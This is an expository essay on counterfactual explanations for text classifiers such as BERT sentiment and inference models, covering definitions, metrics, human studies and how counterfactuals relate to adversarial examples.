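# Counterfactual and adversarial text as a test of what a class means to a language model

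## Text classifiers, decision boundaries and minimal edits

A counterfactual explanation of a text classifier shows a minimal change to a text that would make the classifier label it differently. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) gives the example of a classifier that labels "I liked the movie" positive and "I hated the movie" negative, which shows the verb's influence on the label. *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) reports that such explanations began with models of tabular data, and covers 66 studies of how to produce them for text. These explanations are appealing because the edits might reveal what a class such as "positive review" means to a particular model, which may differ from what it means to the people who named it.

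### Classifiers, from word weights to BERT

A classifier is a function f that takes a text x and returns one label, f(x), from a fixed set. A spam filter has two labels, and a program that identifies languages may have hundreds. The textbook chapter *Logistic Regression and Text Classification* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes several ways to build a classifier. A programmer can write rules by hand, such as a rule that a text is positive if it contains "love" without "don't" in front of it. An algorithm can fit the function to examples that people have labelled, which is called supervised learning. Or a user can ask a large language model for the label.

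The simplest supervised classifiers give each feature of a text, such as the presence of a word, a numerical weight. They multiply each feature by its weight and add up the results, usually with a constant called the bias. If the total, z, is above zero, the label is positive; otherwise it is negative. Logistic regression also converts z into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−z), which is above 0.5 exactly when z is above zero. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a film review complains of a hokey story and second-rate writing but praises the cast and the music. Its total is 0.833, which gives a probability of 0.70 that the review is positive. Each negative word lowers the total by 5.0, so one more would have changed the label.

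Neural classifiers learn their own features. The most common one in this literature is BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000, and replaces each token with an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Successive layers mix these lists, so the numbers for "cast" come to depend on whether "wonderful" or "weak" comes before it. Older systems with whole-word vocabularies could not represent words outside their list. In an example from a University of Washington lecture, such a system replaces "Milky" in a sentence about the Milky Way with an all-purpose token for unknown words. Word-piece vocabularies mostly avoid this because they can build unfamiliar words from familiar pieces.

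BERT is a masked language model. In its first phase of training, the training program picks 15% of the tokens at random, blanks out most of them, and adjusts the model until it predicts the originals well from the words on both sides (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Masked Language Models*). Given "lunch was" and a blank, the model should give a high probability to words like "delicious". Developers can then fine-tune the model by adding a small classifying layer on top and continuing to train it on labelled texts. The classifier that researchers want to explain is often a fine-tuned masked language model, and they may use another one, which still fills in blanks, to propose replacement words.

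All this training uses gradients. The gradient of the model's error gives the rate at which the error changes as each weight changes. Holding the weights fixed and varying the input instead gives the rate at which a label's score changes as a token's embedding changes. In a model that only adds up word weights, the gradient for a word is its weight. In BERT, the gradient is accurate only for very small changes to the embedding, and replacing one word with another is a much larger change. The gradient can help identify which words to change, but the classifier has to be run on the edited text to find out whether the label changes.

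### Two recurring tasks

Most of the experiments use film reviews or pairs of sentences. The standard source of reviews is Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, which researchers usually call IMDb. It has 25,000 "highly polar" reviews for training and another 25,000 for testing. The labels come from the reviewers' own scores. According to the dataset's README on Hugging Face, reviews with a score of 7 out of 10 or more are labelled positive, those with 4 or less are labelled negative, and the labelled data exclude those in between. SST-2 poses the same task with some 70,000 short sentences about films.

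The sentence-pair task is natural language inference. In the SNLI dataset, each item pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and the label records whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In QNLI, which has about 100,000 items, each item pairs a question with a sentence, and the label records whether the sentence contains the answer. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) observe in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* that swapping a few opinion words can often reverse the sentiment of a film review, while changing an entailment often means changing who is in the sentence or what they do.

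### The formal definition

A classifier divides the space of all possible texts into regions, one for each label, and the decision boundary is where these regions meet. Because texts are discrete, the boundary can't be drawn as a line. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) instead work with the division into labels itself. To describe the boundary near a text x, one needs only a distance measure d and the labels of the texts within a small distance of x.

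A counterfactual for x is then the nearest text on the other side:

x' = argmin d(x, x') subject to f(x') ≠ f(x)

The counterfactual x' is the text closest to the original x among all those to which the model gives a different label. Many authors also specify which label x' must receive, called the contrast class q, and require f(x') = q. This requirement only matters when there are more than two labels. In SNLI, which has three, the shortest way from "entailment" to "neutral" may not be the shortest way to "contradiction". *A General Search-based Framework for Generating Textual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) states the explanation as a conditional: had x been x', the classification would have been different. Anyone with access to the classifier can check this by running the classifier on x', whereas most explanations of neural networks can't be checked this way.

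The true minimal edit is hard to find because there are so many candidates. Replacing one token of a ten-token sentence with another from BERT's vocabulary gives about 300,000 variants, and replacing two gives about 40 billion. Practical methods use gradients or a second language model to search a small part of this space, and return the best edit they find. Kalyvas and colleagues therefore warn against reading "minimal" as a claim about every possible text in the language.

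### A toy review and three edits

Consider a linear sentiment model with no bias term and a whole-word vocabulary, and the review "A dull plot but a wonderful cast. 7/10". Three of the review's tokens have nonzero weights: "dull" at −1.5, "wonderful" at +1.2 and "7/10" at +2.0. The weights sum to +1.7, so the model labels the review positive. Each of the following single-word replacements makes the label negative.

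| Edit | Weight of the new token | New total | Model's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7/10 → 4/10 | −2.0 | −1.5 + 1.2 − 2.0 = −2.3 | negative |
| wonderful → weak | −1.0 | −1.5 − 1.0 + 2.0 = −0.5 | negative |
| 7/10 → seven/10 | 0 (unseen token) | −1.5 + 1.2 + 0 = −0.3 | negative |

If distance means the number of words changed, the three edits are equally far from the original, and the definition gives no basis for choosing between them. A human reader would treat them differently. Ending the review with 4/10 makes it unfavourable, and IMDb's rule would label it so. Replacing "wonderful" with "weak" makes the review critical of both plot and cast but leaves the score at seven. Many readers would probably call that negative, though it stays positive under IMDb's rule. Writing "seven/10" changes nothing for a reader, so that edit is an adversarial example, an input that changes the model's label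 while the true label (the one a competent reader would give) stays the same. It still meets the formal definition, because that definition does not refer to readers.

The label also depends heavily on the rating. Without it, the weights of the review's words sum to −0.3, so replacing "7/10" with any token of zero weight would flip the label, as "seven/10" does. Removing "wonderful" leaves the total at +0.5, so replacing that word flips the label only if the new word has a weight below −0.5.

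### Measuring an edit

Researchers usually judge counterfactuals on validity, minimality and plausibility. An edit is valid if it changes the model's label, and over N inputs the share of valid edits is the flip rate:

flip rate = (1/N) Σ 1[f(xᵢ') ≠ f(xᵢ)]

where the bracket counts 1 for a changed label and 0 otherwise. All three toy edits are valid. Papers differ in small ways over what they count. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *iFlip*, stop their search only when the classifier returns the label they aimed for, yet their reported rate counts any change of label. On a three-label task the looser count can come out higher. Kalyvas and colleagues call the flip rate "faithfulness", a word that more commonly means whether an explanation matches what in fact drives a model's decision. A changed label is weaker evidence than that.

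Minimality is closeness to the smallest change that would flip the label. Nobody knows that smallest change for a real classifier, so researchers report the distance from the original text. They usually use the Levenshtein or edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. Lecture slides from the University of Waterloo use characters as the unit, as a spelling checker would. Researchers working on counterfactuals more often count words and divide by the length of the text. The toy review has eight words, so each of its edits scores 1/8, or 0.125. The scores differ when the unit is characters. Changing 7/10 to 4/10 takes one substitution, changing 7/10 to seven/10 takes five operations, and changing "wonderful" to "weak" takes seven. Which edit is minimal therefore depends on the distance used, and that choice can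 decide which explanation a user gets.

Some papers measure semantic similarity instead. They use a separate language model to turn each text into a single vector, then take the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Rewrites that share few words but keep the meaning can then still score as similar. The measure doesn't quite fit the purpose, though, because an edit that turns praise into blame should change the meaning.

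A plausible edit reads like text that could naturally occur. The standard automatic measure is perplexity, which scores how predictable the text is to another language model, typically GPT-2, a model from 2019. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 100 means that the language model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 100 equally likely tokens. Lower is better, but long or unusual originals have different perplexities to begin with, so *TIGTEC* (2023) compares the edited text's perplexity with that of the original. McAleese and Keane report medians so that a few extreme texts do not distort the result. Predictability is only a proxy for plausibility, because a bland sentence will score well whether or not anyone would write it about the film in question.

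These measures trade off against each other. McAleese and Keane ran five search methods on a BERT classifier for SST-2. The method with the highest flip rate, 0.96, produced text with a median perplexity of 489. The most fluent method had a perplexity of 139 but changed the label only 35% of the time, and its text was also the least similar to the original wording. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) also worry that neither flip rate nor textual similarity measures whether a person could use the explanation to predict what the model will do next.

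### Three things called a class

"Positive review" can refer to a human concept (roughly, that the writer thought well of the film), to the dataset labels meant to record that concept, or to the region of inputs that a given model labels "positive". A counterfactual is evidence about the model's region, but it is easy to mistake it for evidence about the concept or the dataset labels.

A dataset's labels don't always match the concept they are meant to capture. IMDb's labels record the reviewers' scores, but a reader sees only the text (which may include the score, as in the toy review). When Gardner and colleagues tested themselves on at least 100 IMDb reviews, their answers matched the labels 94.3% of the time. The mismatch in SNLI is more systematic. Gardner and colleagues cite a finding that the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in its entailment examples, though they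 are common in its contradictions. A sentence about a cat can be entailed by another, but a model that learned to count "cat" against entailment would still do well on the test data, which have the same gap.

To test how far models' regions depart from the concept, Gardner and colleagues made small changes to test items by hand, without consulting any model, so that the true label changed. A BERT classifier that scored 93.8% on the original IMDb test reviews scored 84.2% on the altered ones, while the researchers' own score fell only to 93.9%. The classifier labelled both the original and its altered partner correctly in 77.8% of cases. That is good by the standard of the ten datasets in the study, but the model's boundary still disagrees with the human one in more than a fifth of the pairs.

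IMDb contains no labelled reviews with a score of 5 or 6. A classifier trained on it must still label lukewarm reviews as positive or negative, but the training labels provide little evidence for where to divide them. Minimal edits are likely to produce lukewarm reviews like these, because the search stops as soon as the label changes.

A model's criterion for a class is the set of text properties that determine whether a text falls in the model's region for that class. In this sense, the criterion is what the class means to the model. The toy model's criterion is its list of weights, which shows that a rating of 7/10 outweighs a dull plot. BERT has about 100 million parameters and no such list, so researchers change the text and see whether the label changes.

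## The argument from how people explain

The case for treating edits as evidence of a model's criterion starts with how people explain their judgments. Someone can explain why a review is positive by describing a nearly identical review that isn't and pointing to the difference. Several researchers argue that a program can explain a classifier's labels in the same way.

### The premises

Pope and Fern (2021), in *Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search*, give the argument in a few sentences, as the motivation for an algorithm that finds edits with the help of the model's gradients. A person, they write, can explain why an example belongs to a class by constructing a version that is "minimally altered but belongs to a different class". Comparing the two "highlights the critical aspects signifying the concept class". They propose a similar approach to learn the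 classification criteria of neural models. As premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. People explain why something belongs to a class by describing a minimally altered version that falls outside it.
2. The difference between the original and the altered version isolates the features that signify the class.
3. A search program can produce such pairs for a classifier, each consisting of a text and a minimally edited version with a different label.

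Conclusion: the differences within these pairs show the classifier's criterion for the class.

The conclusion follows only if premise 2 is true of the pairs a program finds as well as the pairs people think up. Pope and Fern use the word "similar" to extend the premise from people's pairs to the program's, so the argument is an analogy. Its strength depends on how much the program's situation has in common with the human explainer's.

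### Why p rather than q?

Philosophers tied explanation to alternatives long before anyone applied the idea to classifiers. In the 1970s David Lewis analysed causation as counterfactual dependence, on which a spark caused a fire if the fire would not have happened without the spark. To judge that, one considers the closest possible world without the spark, which otherwise differs from ours as little as possible, and asks whether the fire happens there. A counterfactual for a text resembles such a world, but the program works in the opposite direction, starting from a different outcome, the new label, and searching for the smallest change that produces it.

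Bas van Fraassen (1980) and Peter Lipton (1990) held that a request for an explanation has the form "why p rather than q?". In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences and concluded that everyday explanations are contrastive in this sense, even when the person asking doesn't state q. Suppose someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" explains why she opened it rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since the heat was a reason to do either.

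Lipton calls p the fact and q the foil. For a classifier, the foil is the contrast class. Miller warns against confusing the foil with the counterfactual. A foil is an alternative outcome, such as the label "negative", while a counterfactual is an alternative to the cause, such as an edited review. Miller also cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who think that not every why-question has a foil. In their view, people also ask about plain facts, typically out of curiosity, and these questions call for an unbroken causal story.

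Miller's review also found that people explain selectively, citing one or two causes from a possibly endless number. In one of Miller's examples, a program sorts pictures of arthropods by their legs, eyes, wings and stingers, and labels one picture a beetle. Six legs are enough to explain why the label is "beetle" and not "spider", since spiders have eight. But bees and flies also have six legs, so this answer doesn't explain what makes something a beetle. In Miller's simplified table, beetles and flies differ only in the number of eyes. Contrastive explanations are easier to give than full ones because they leave out whatever the two classes share, so a single contrast cannot supply the whole criterion.

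Lipton argued, as Miller recounts, that a full answer to "why p rather than not-p?" would have to list all the causes of p. This raises a further difficulty for sentiment classifiers with two labels, where "negative" means "not positive". If Lipton is right, a one-word edit to a film review can only partly explain why the model calls it positive.

Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, apply these ideas to text, using a second language model to write the edits. They illustrate the role of the contrast class with an invented question, "Where can you find a clean pillow case that is not in use?", whose answer is "the drawer". To explain why the answer isn't "on the bed", one can delete "not", because pillow cases in use are on beds. To explain why it isn't "in the laundry hamper", one can change "clean" to "dirty". Each edit changes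 only one of the question's two conditions, so a user who saw only the first edit could reasonably think that cleanliness had nothing to do with the answer.

### Learning a class from contrasts

Ross and colleagues credit a 2017 study of category learning by Chin-Parker and Cantelon with the finding that human explanations cite contrastive features, which are those that would produce the contrast case if changed in a particular way. Other experiments on category learning support the premise that contrasts can teach people what belongs to a class. In *Relational concept learning via guided interactive discovery* (Patterson, Landy and Kurtz, 2017), learners modified examples of an unfamiliar category and saw whether the results still belonged to it. A comparison group learned by identifying members and saw seven times as many positive examples. The learners who modified examples still classified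 new ones more accurately, while the comparison group tended to apply the category too widely. Modifying examples in this way is close to what a counterfactual search does, except that the learners could choose changes that tested what they did not yet understand.

Altenhof and Lupyan (2025), in *The role of contrast in category learning*, varied the contrast and kept the category the same. They arranged 32 abstract shapes in a circle, so that shapes close together looked alike, and divided the circle into four categories with invented names such as "toma". In each training trial, the 223 participants saw a name and two shapes and chose the shape that fitted the name. The wrong shape always came from a neighbouring category, on one side of the target for one group and on the other side for the other group. When participants later misnamed a shape, they used the name of the neighbouring category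 they had seen as a contrast less often than the name of the other neighbour, although both were equally far away on the circle.

Altenhof and Lupyan trained people only on typical shapes, and the benefit of contrast was smaller for atypical shapes near the category borders. Minimal edits produce mostly borderline cases, and the experiment did not test whether training on borderline pairs would teach a category equally well. Contrast may also exaggerate the features of a class as well as isolate them. In *Memory for Category Information Is Idealized Through Contrast With Competing Options*, changing the available response options systematically distorted what people remembered about novel, energy-source and political categories.

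The evidence for premise 1 is mixed: people do use contrasts, but how often depends on the situation. In *How contrast situations affect the assignment of causality in symmetric physical settings*, participants explained why an object floats in a liquid. They used contrasts in 35.5% of explanations when they had nothing to compare the object with, and in 64.4% when the experimenters added a contrasting case.

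The word "minimally" has less support. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) asked people to produce counterfactuals for handwritten digits and doodles that an AI system had misclassified, then compared the results with those of several algorithms. People made meaningful changes, larger than necessary, that brought the image closer to a typical member of the other class. The participants were dealing with errors, which may have encouraged them to make the correct class unmistakable. Still, people probably wouldn't choose the smallest edit that crosses a decision boundary as an explanation.

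### Counterfactuals for automated decisions

In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) applied counterfactual explanation to automated decisions during a debate over whether European data protection law gives people a right to an explanation. They argued that the law creates no binding right, but that organisations should offer explanations anyway. In their example, a bank turns down a loan applicant who earns £30,000 a year and explains that an income of £45,000 would have been enough. This explanation could help the applicant understand the decision, contest it or get a different one next time, without the bank having to disclose how its model works.

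Wachter and colleagues took their philosophical basis from theories of knowledge. Some philosophers hold that a person knows something only if they would not believe it if it were false. Wachter and colleagues adapt this condition to explain beliefs, so that q explains a person's belief in p when the person would stop believing p if q were false. They give the example of someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn. The star sign explains the trust, though it has no bearing on whether the person deserves it. The approach is therefore well suited to finding out what a class means to a model, since a counterfactual can reveal what the label depends on even when the model is wrong about the text.

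Their method searches for an input x' that minimises

(f_q(x') − t)² + λ‖x − x'‖₁

Here f_q(x') is the probability the model gives to the contrast class q, and t is the target probability. The first term is small when these two are close. The second term adds up the sizes of the changes to the input, and λ sets how heavily they count. The method suits inputs such as income, which can change by small amounts, but it doesn't apply directly to words.

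Wachter and colleagues claim less for the result than Pope and Fern do. They write that a counterfactual describes how a decision depends on external facts, and they contrast this with explanations of an algorithm's internal logic. They also think that several different counterfactuals will often be more helpful than the closest one. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) similarly classes counterfactuals as local explanations, which explain a single output, and has a separate category for explanations of a whole class. Inferring the model's criterion from one text goes beyond the original proposal and needs its own defence.

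### A search program in place of an explainer

A person who explains why a review is positive already knows what "positive" means, and can choose a change to the review that shows something important about that meaning. They can also choose a contrast to suit the listener. Miller emphasises that explanation is social in this way, because explainers consider what they think the listener already believes. If the listener asks which difference mattered, the explainer can answer.

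A search program does none of these things. Pope and Fern's search and the one by Ross and colleagues both stop as soon as the classifier returns the other label, and neither has a concept of a positive review to check the edit against. When several edits of similar size would work, the order in which the program tries them can determine which one the user sees.

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that every explanation requires semantics, by which they mean a relation between the parts of the input and things that people understand. They think the loan example succeeds because its inputs, such as income, are already meaningful. The same calculation applied to the pixels of a photograph can return a pattern of changes that no one can interpret. Text is an awkward case because its words mean something to readers, so an edit will look like an explanation even if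 the classifier doesn't use the words as readers do.

Premise 2 also has a problem that doesn't depend on what the program understands. Miller summarises a definition of causation by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Roughly, a set of facts caused an outcome if both occurred, if other values for those facts would have prevented the outcome, and if the set includes nothing irrelevant. The toy review was "A dull plot but a wonderful cast. 7/10". If the model's vocabulary also includes "unwatchable", with a weight of −3.5, replacing "dull" with "unwatchable" brings the total to −3.5 + 1.2 + 2.0 = −0.3, and the label changes to negative. By the definition, the presence of "dull" in that position helped cause the positive label, yet "dull" counts against a positive label in this model. The edit shows the effect of "unwatchable", and a user who took "dull" as a sign of the positive class would be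 wrong about which way the model counts it.

A defender of the argument can reply that a counterfactual from a search program should be treated as the result of an experiment. An experimenter can find out which features of a picture a trained pigeon responds to by changing them one at a time, without needing the pigeon or the apparatus to explain anything. On this view, it doesn't matter that the program doesn't understand the class, because the classifier's response provides the evidence. It also doesn't matter that people prefer larger edits, though this weakens the claim that minimal edits will feel natural to them.

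Users can also learn from further edits some of what a human explainer could tell them. Changing "wonderful" to "weak" makes the toy review negative, but a user can't tell whether the missing praise or the added criticism was responsible. Replacing "wonderful" with a word of zero weight leaves the label positive, so losing the praise was not enough to change it.

Given this reply, a weaker version of the argument still holds. Premise 3 is fairly well supported, since the best method in McAleese and Keane's comparison changed nearly every label, although its edits may not have been minimal. Premise 2 has to be weakened to the claim that a particular change was enough to alter the label of a particular text. Each counterfactual then provides one fact about the model's criterion, and describing the criterion itself requires combining many such facts and testing the description on new texts.

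### Do people learn a system's rule?

Even an accurate counterfactual may fail to teach anyone how a model behaves. Madsen and colleagues distinguish between functionally-grounded tests, which check whether an explanation reflects the model, and human-grounded tests, which check whether it is useful to people. One human-grounded measure is simulatability, or how well people who have seen the explanations can predict the model's answers. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review in which only 21% of 117 papers on counterfactual explanation included tests with people.

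Warren and colleagues tested 127 people on a simulated app that judged whether a person was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used five features: units drunk, weight, drinking time, gender and whether the person's stomach was full. In the training phase, participants predicted the app's decision in 40 cases and received feedback after each one. With the feedback, the counterfactual group read how a change to one feature would have altered the decision, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. The causal group read that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units, and the control group read only that he was over the limit. All three groups then predicted 40 new cases without feedback or explanations.

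| Group | People | Accuracy over both phases | Satisfaction score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 41 | 0.636 | 27.83 | 26.15 |
| Causal | 43 | 0.614 | 22.79 | 20.21 |
| Control | 43 | 0.590 | 25.86 | 23.12 |

The counterfactual group predicted the app's decisions significantly better than the control group, but by less than five percentage points. Guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. The counterfactual group did not predict them significantly better than the causal group, even though its members were more satisfied with their explanations and trusted the app more. The explanations also did not make people improve more between the two phases.

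Participants improved on gender and stomach fullness, which have two possible values each, but not on the numerical features. Warren and colleagues suspect that features with many possible values are harder to learn. If so, text could be especially difficult, since any position in a sentence can hold thousands of different words.

Other studies have been less favourable. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a simulated app that advised on insulin doses. People who received contrastive rules reported a better understanding of the system than the control group did, but they were no better at predicting its advice and tended to follow it even when it was wrong. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), which concerned loan applications, counterfactuals lowered people's understanding of the AI's information compared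 with AI assistance alone. People also understood counterfactuals less well than explanations based on feature importance.

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, tested whether a single counterfactual contains too little information. Their 236 participants estimated house prices with the help of an AI model. One group received no explanation, another received feature importance scores, a third received single counterfactuals, and a fourth received interval counterfactuals, which give a range of values for each feature instead of one. When participants could see the model's prediction, the interval group estimated the true price significantly better than the group without explanations, but the single-counterfactual group did not (p = 0.079). The interval group also delegated more decisions to the model when it had full information about the house.

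In another part of the experiment, participants predicted the model's output for new houses, and no group did significantly better than the others. The intervals seem to have helped people use a prediction they could see, without teaching them the rule behind it. Part of the benefit may have come from staying closer to the model's prediction, since participants generally made larger errors when they relied on their own judgement.

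All of these systems used a short list of named features, so participants knew which feature had changed. The reader of an edited review has to infer this. When "wonderful" becomes "weak", the change could matter because of the particular words, the opinion they express or the fact that they describe the cast. The closest equivalent of an interval for a text classifier would be a list of replacements for "wonderful", some that change the label and some that don't.

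## Counterfactual and adversarial inputs compared

The search that produces a counterfactual is also a standard way to attack a classifier. Since 2014, researchers have looked for tiny changes to images that make neural networks mislabel them, and have treated the results as evidence of a fault. Browne and Swift point out that both searches solve the same minimisation problem. Yet the result seems to explain the decision when the input is a loan application and is a baffling error when the input is a photograph, a contrast they call the "explanatory divide". An edited film review could be either an explanation or an error. If the edit only exposes a fault, it may be poor evidence of what "positive" means to the model.

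### Distance and possible worlds

Wachter and colleagues had already noticed the overlap, and described an adversarial perturbation as "a counterfactual by a different name". They thought that two things separated them in practice. One was the distance measure. Attacks on images usually spread small changes over many pixels, but people find it easier to understand changes to a few variables. They therefore recommended a distance that adds up the changes after scaling each one by how much the feature usually varies:

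d(x, x') = Σₖ |xₖ − x'ₖ| / MADₖ

Here MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which is the median distance of its values from their median. Minimising this sum tends to leave most features unchanged. The other difference was realism, because adversarial images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images and so don't describe a possible world, which a counterfactual is supposed to do.

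Browne and Swift reject both sparsity and possible worlds as grounds for distinguishing counterfactual from adversarial inputs. They cite an experiment in which changing a single pixel was enough, in most cases, to make a network choose at least one other class. That edit is as sparse as possible but explains nothing. Adversarial inputs can also exist in the real world, since other researchers have printed adversarial images and photographed them with cheap cameras, and the attacks still worked.

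Both objections also apply to text. Each of the three edits to the toy review changes one word, so sparsity doesn't distinguish the adversarial edit from the other two. Realism doesn't either, since some reviewers probably write "seven/10".

### Whether the edited parts carry meaning

Browne and Swift require the parts of an input to mean something to people, as income does and a single pixel does not. They attribute the difference between counterfactual and adversarial inputs to this requirement. A counterfactual showing that a hiring decision depended on race explains the decision and gives grounds for rejecting it.

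One suggestion for images is to look for meaning inside the network. In an invented example, a network labels a picture "building" because a hidden unit that responds to hubcaps has an activation of 0.32. If the activation had been 0.87, the label would have been "car". But many hidden units have no such clear meaning. One unit that researchers examined responded to cats and foxes but also to cars.

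They count letters as raw data, along with pixels, but don't discuss whole words. Words are more like income than like pixels, so their account implies that even adversarial word-level edits can explain a decision. The edit from "7/10" to "seven/10" supports this by showing that the model responds to a particular token and not to the rating it expresses, which is useful to know in the same way as the dependence on race.

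But the meaning of a word can also mislead. Suppose an SNLI premise describes a dog, and changing "dog" to "cat" in the hypothesis changes the model's label from entailment to contradiction. The label may have changed because a dog isn't a cat, or because the gap in SNLI's examples makes the model less likely to predict entailment when the hypothesis contains "cat". The edit alone can't show which explanation is right, though a reader will naturally assume the first.

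### The true label and the size of the edit

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that counterfactuals and adversarial examples differ by definition. A classifier that gives every input its true label has no adversarial examples, because those must be misclassified, but it still has counterfactuals. For a handwritten 3, a program can find the most similar image that the classifier labels 9, and that image really will be a 9.

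On this account, an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual may or may not be. The other difference is closeness. With y(x) for the true label of x, the definitions are:

- c is a counterfactual to x if d(c, x) is minimal subject to f(c) ≠ f(x)
- a is adversarial to x if d(a, x) < ε, f(a) ≠ f(x) and f(a) ≠ y(a)

If there are only two labels and the model labels the original correctly, an edit that flips the model's label to a wrong one must have left the true label unchanged. With three labels, the model's new label can be wrong even if the true label has changed. For example, an edit might change an SNLI item's true label from entailment to neutral while the model's label moves from entailment to contradiction. Freiesleben would call this edit adversarial, but it would not qualify under a definition that requires the true label to stay the same.

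An attacker can accept any edit smaller than ε, and may prefer one that goes well past the boundary because it is more likely to fool other models. An explanation needs the nearest edit. Suppose a higher income alone would have secured a loan, but the search returns an alternative with a higher income and a different gender. Gender would then look like a cause of the refusal even if it had no effect. The same can happen when a search changes three words of a review and only one change was needed. Restoring each word in turn and rerunning the classifier would show which changes were unnecessary.

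Freiesleben also disputes the answer based on meaning. If a bank's model favours pet owners, a loan applicant who falsely reports two extra pets has attacked the model through a meaningful feature. Other researchers have built attacks on tabular data by asking experts which features are irrelevant and changing those. On this view, image searches produce so many errors because the input space is so large. Training images fill a tiny part of it, so the nearest input with another label usually lies where the classifier has seen no data and its labels are unreliable. Training examples also fill little of the space of possible token sequences, which suggests that unconstrained searches over text will have a similar problem.

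Researchers still disagree about what makes an input adversarial. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) treats an edit as adversarial if it moves the input outside the data distribution. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) uses the size of the perturbation instead, and explicitly departs from Freiesleben's criterion. The true label is the most useful dividing line for finding out how a model's criterion differs from a human concept, because it brings the human concept into the comparison. It also requires the most work, since someone has to supply the label. Freiesleben acknowledges this, and adds that some inputs have no true label because even experts disagree about them. Many lukewarm reviews are probably like this.

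### When the two searches return the same input

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out when methods from the two fields give identical results. They studied tabular data and approximated the classifier near x by a linear score, s(x) = w·x + b, whose sign determines the label. The shortest route to the decision boundary then runs in the direction of w, and the step that reaches it is

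δ = −(s(x) / ‖w‖²) w

DeepFool, an attack from 2016, takes this step. The method of Wachter and colleagues does too if the target score is zero and the distance penalty is weak enough for the search to reach it. A widely used attack by Carlini and Wagner also takes this step with a suitable setting. The results can differ under other settings, but Pawelczyk and colleagues derive upper limits on the difference, which are lower when the score of x is already close to the target.

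The proof uses Euclidean distance, so it doesn't cover the sparse distance that was supposed to make counterfactuals easier to understand. Requiring realistic results doesn't guarantee a difference between counterfactuals and adversarial examples either. The paper compares a counterfactual method and an attack that both search through the outputs of a generative model to keep the results realistic. The two have the same objective if they use the same generative model and neither holds any feature fixed.

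None of these conditions depends on the true label, so one program can return x' as an explanation and another can return the same x' as an attack. Someone still has to judge whether the model has mislabelled it.

### Adversarial changes as predictive features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples show that a model uses patterns people ignore, and are not mere accidents of training. They define a feature as a function g that turns an input x into a number. With labels y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that the average of y·g(x) is above zero. It is robust if this average stays above zero when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each input. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust, and ordinary training does not penalize a classifier for using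 it.

To test whether such features exist, they slightly altered each training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, so that an existing classifier assigned it to a new class. They then relabelled the image with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

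| Training data | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images |
|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% |
| Perturbed images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% |
| Perturbed images, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% |

Guessing would give an accuracy of about 10%. In the last row, everything a person could see in the images pointed to the wrong label, so the perturbations must have carried information that also holds for ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that as long as models rely on such features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model.

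Later work has narrowed this conclusion. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, calculated that faint robust features in the perturbed images could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a model on unperturbed images that were all mislabelled, and it still generalised to the original test set. This suggests a new model can learn a lot from an old model's errors, whatever caused them. People may also be better able to perceive these features than the theory implies. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed the computer's labels at rates well above chance for most adversarial images.

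In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed attacks that fooled one network but not ten others trained for the same task. The attacks succeeded 98.6% of the time against their target, but only 0.8% transferred to a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with these images, accuracy on the ordinary test set was 2.5%, compared with 23.7% for the standard attack. Some adversarial examples therefore seem to result from quirks of a single network. Ilyas and colleagues had not ruled this out, since they claimed only that useful non-robust features are one source of adversarial examples.

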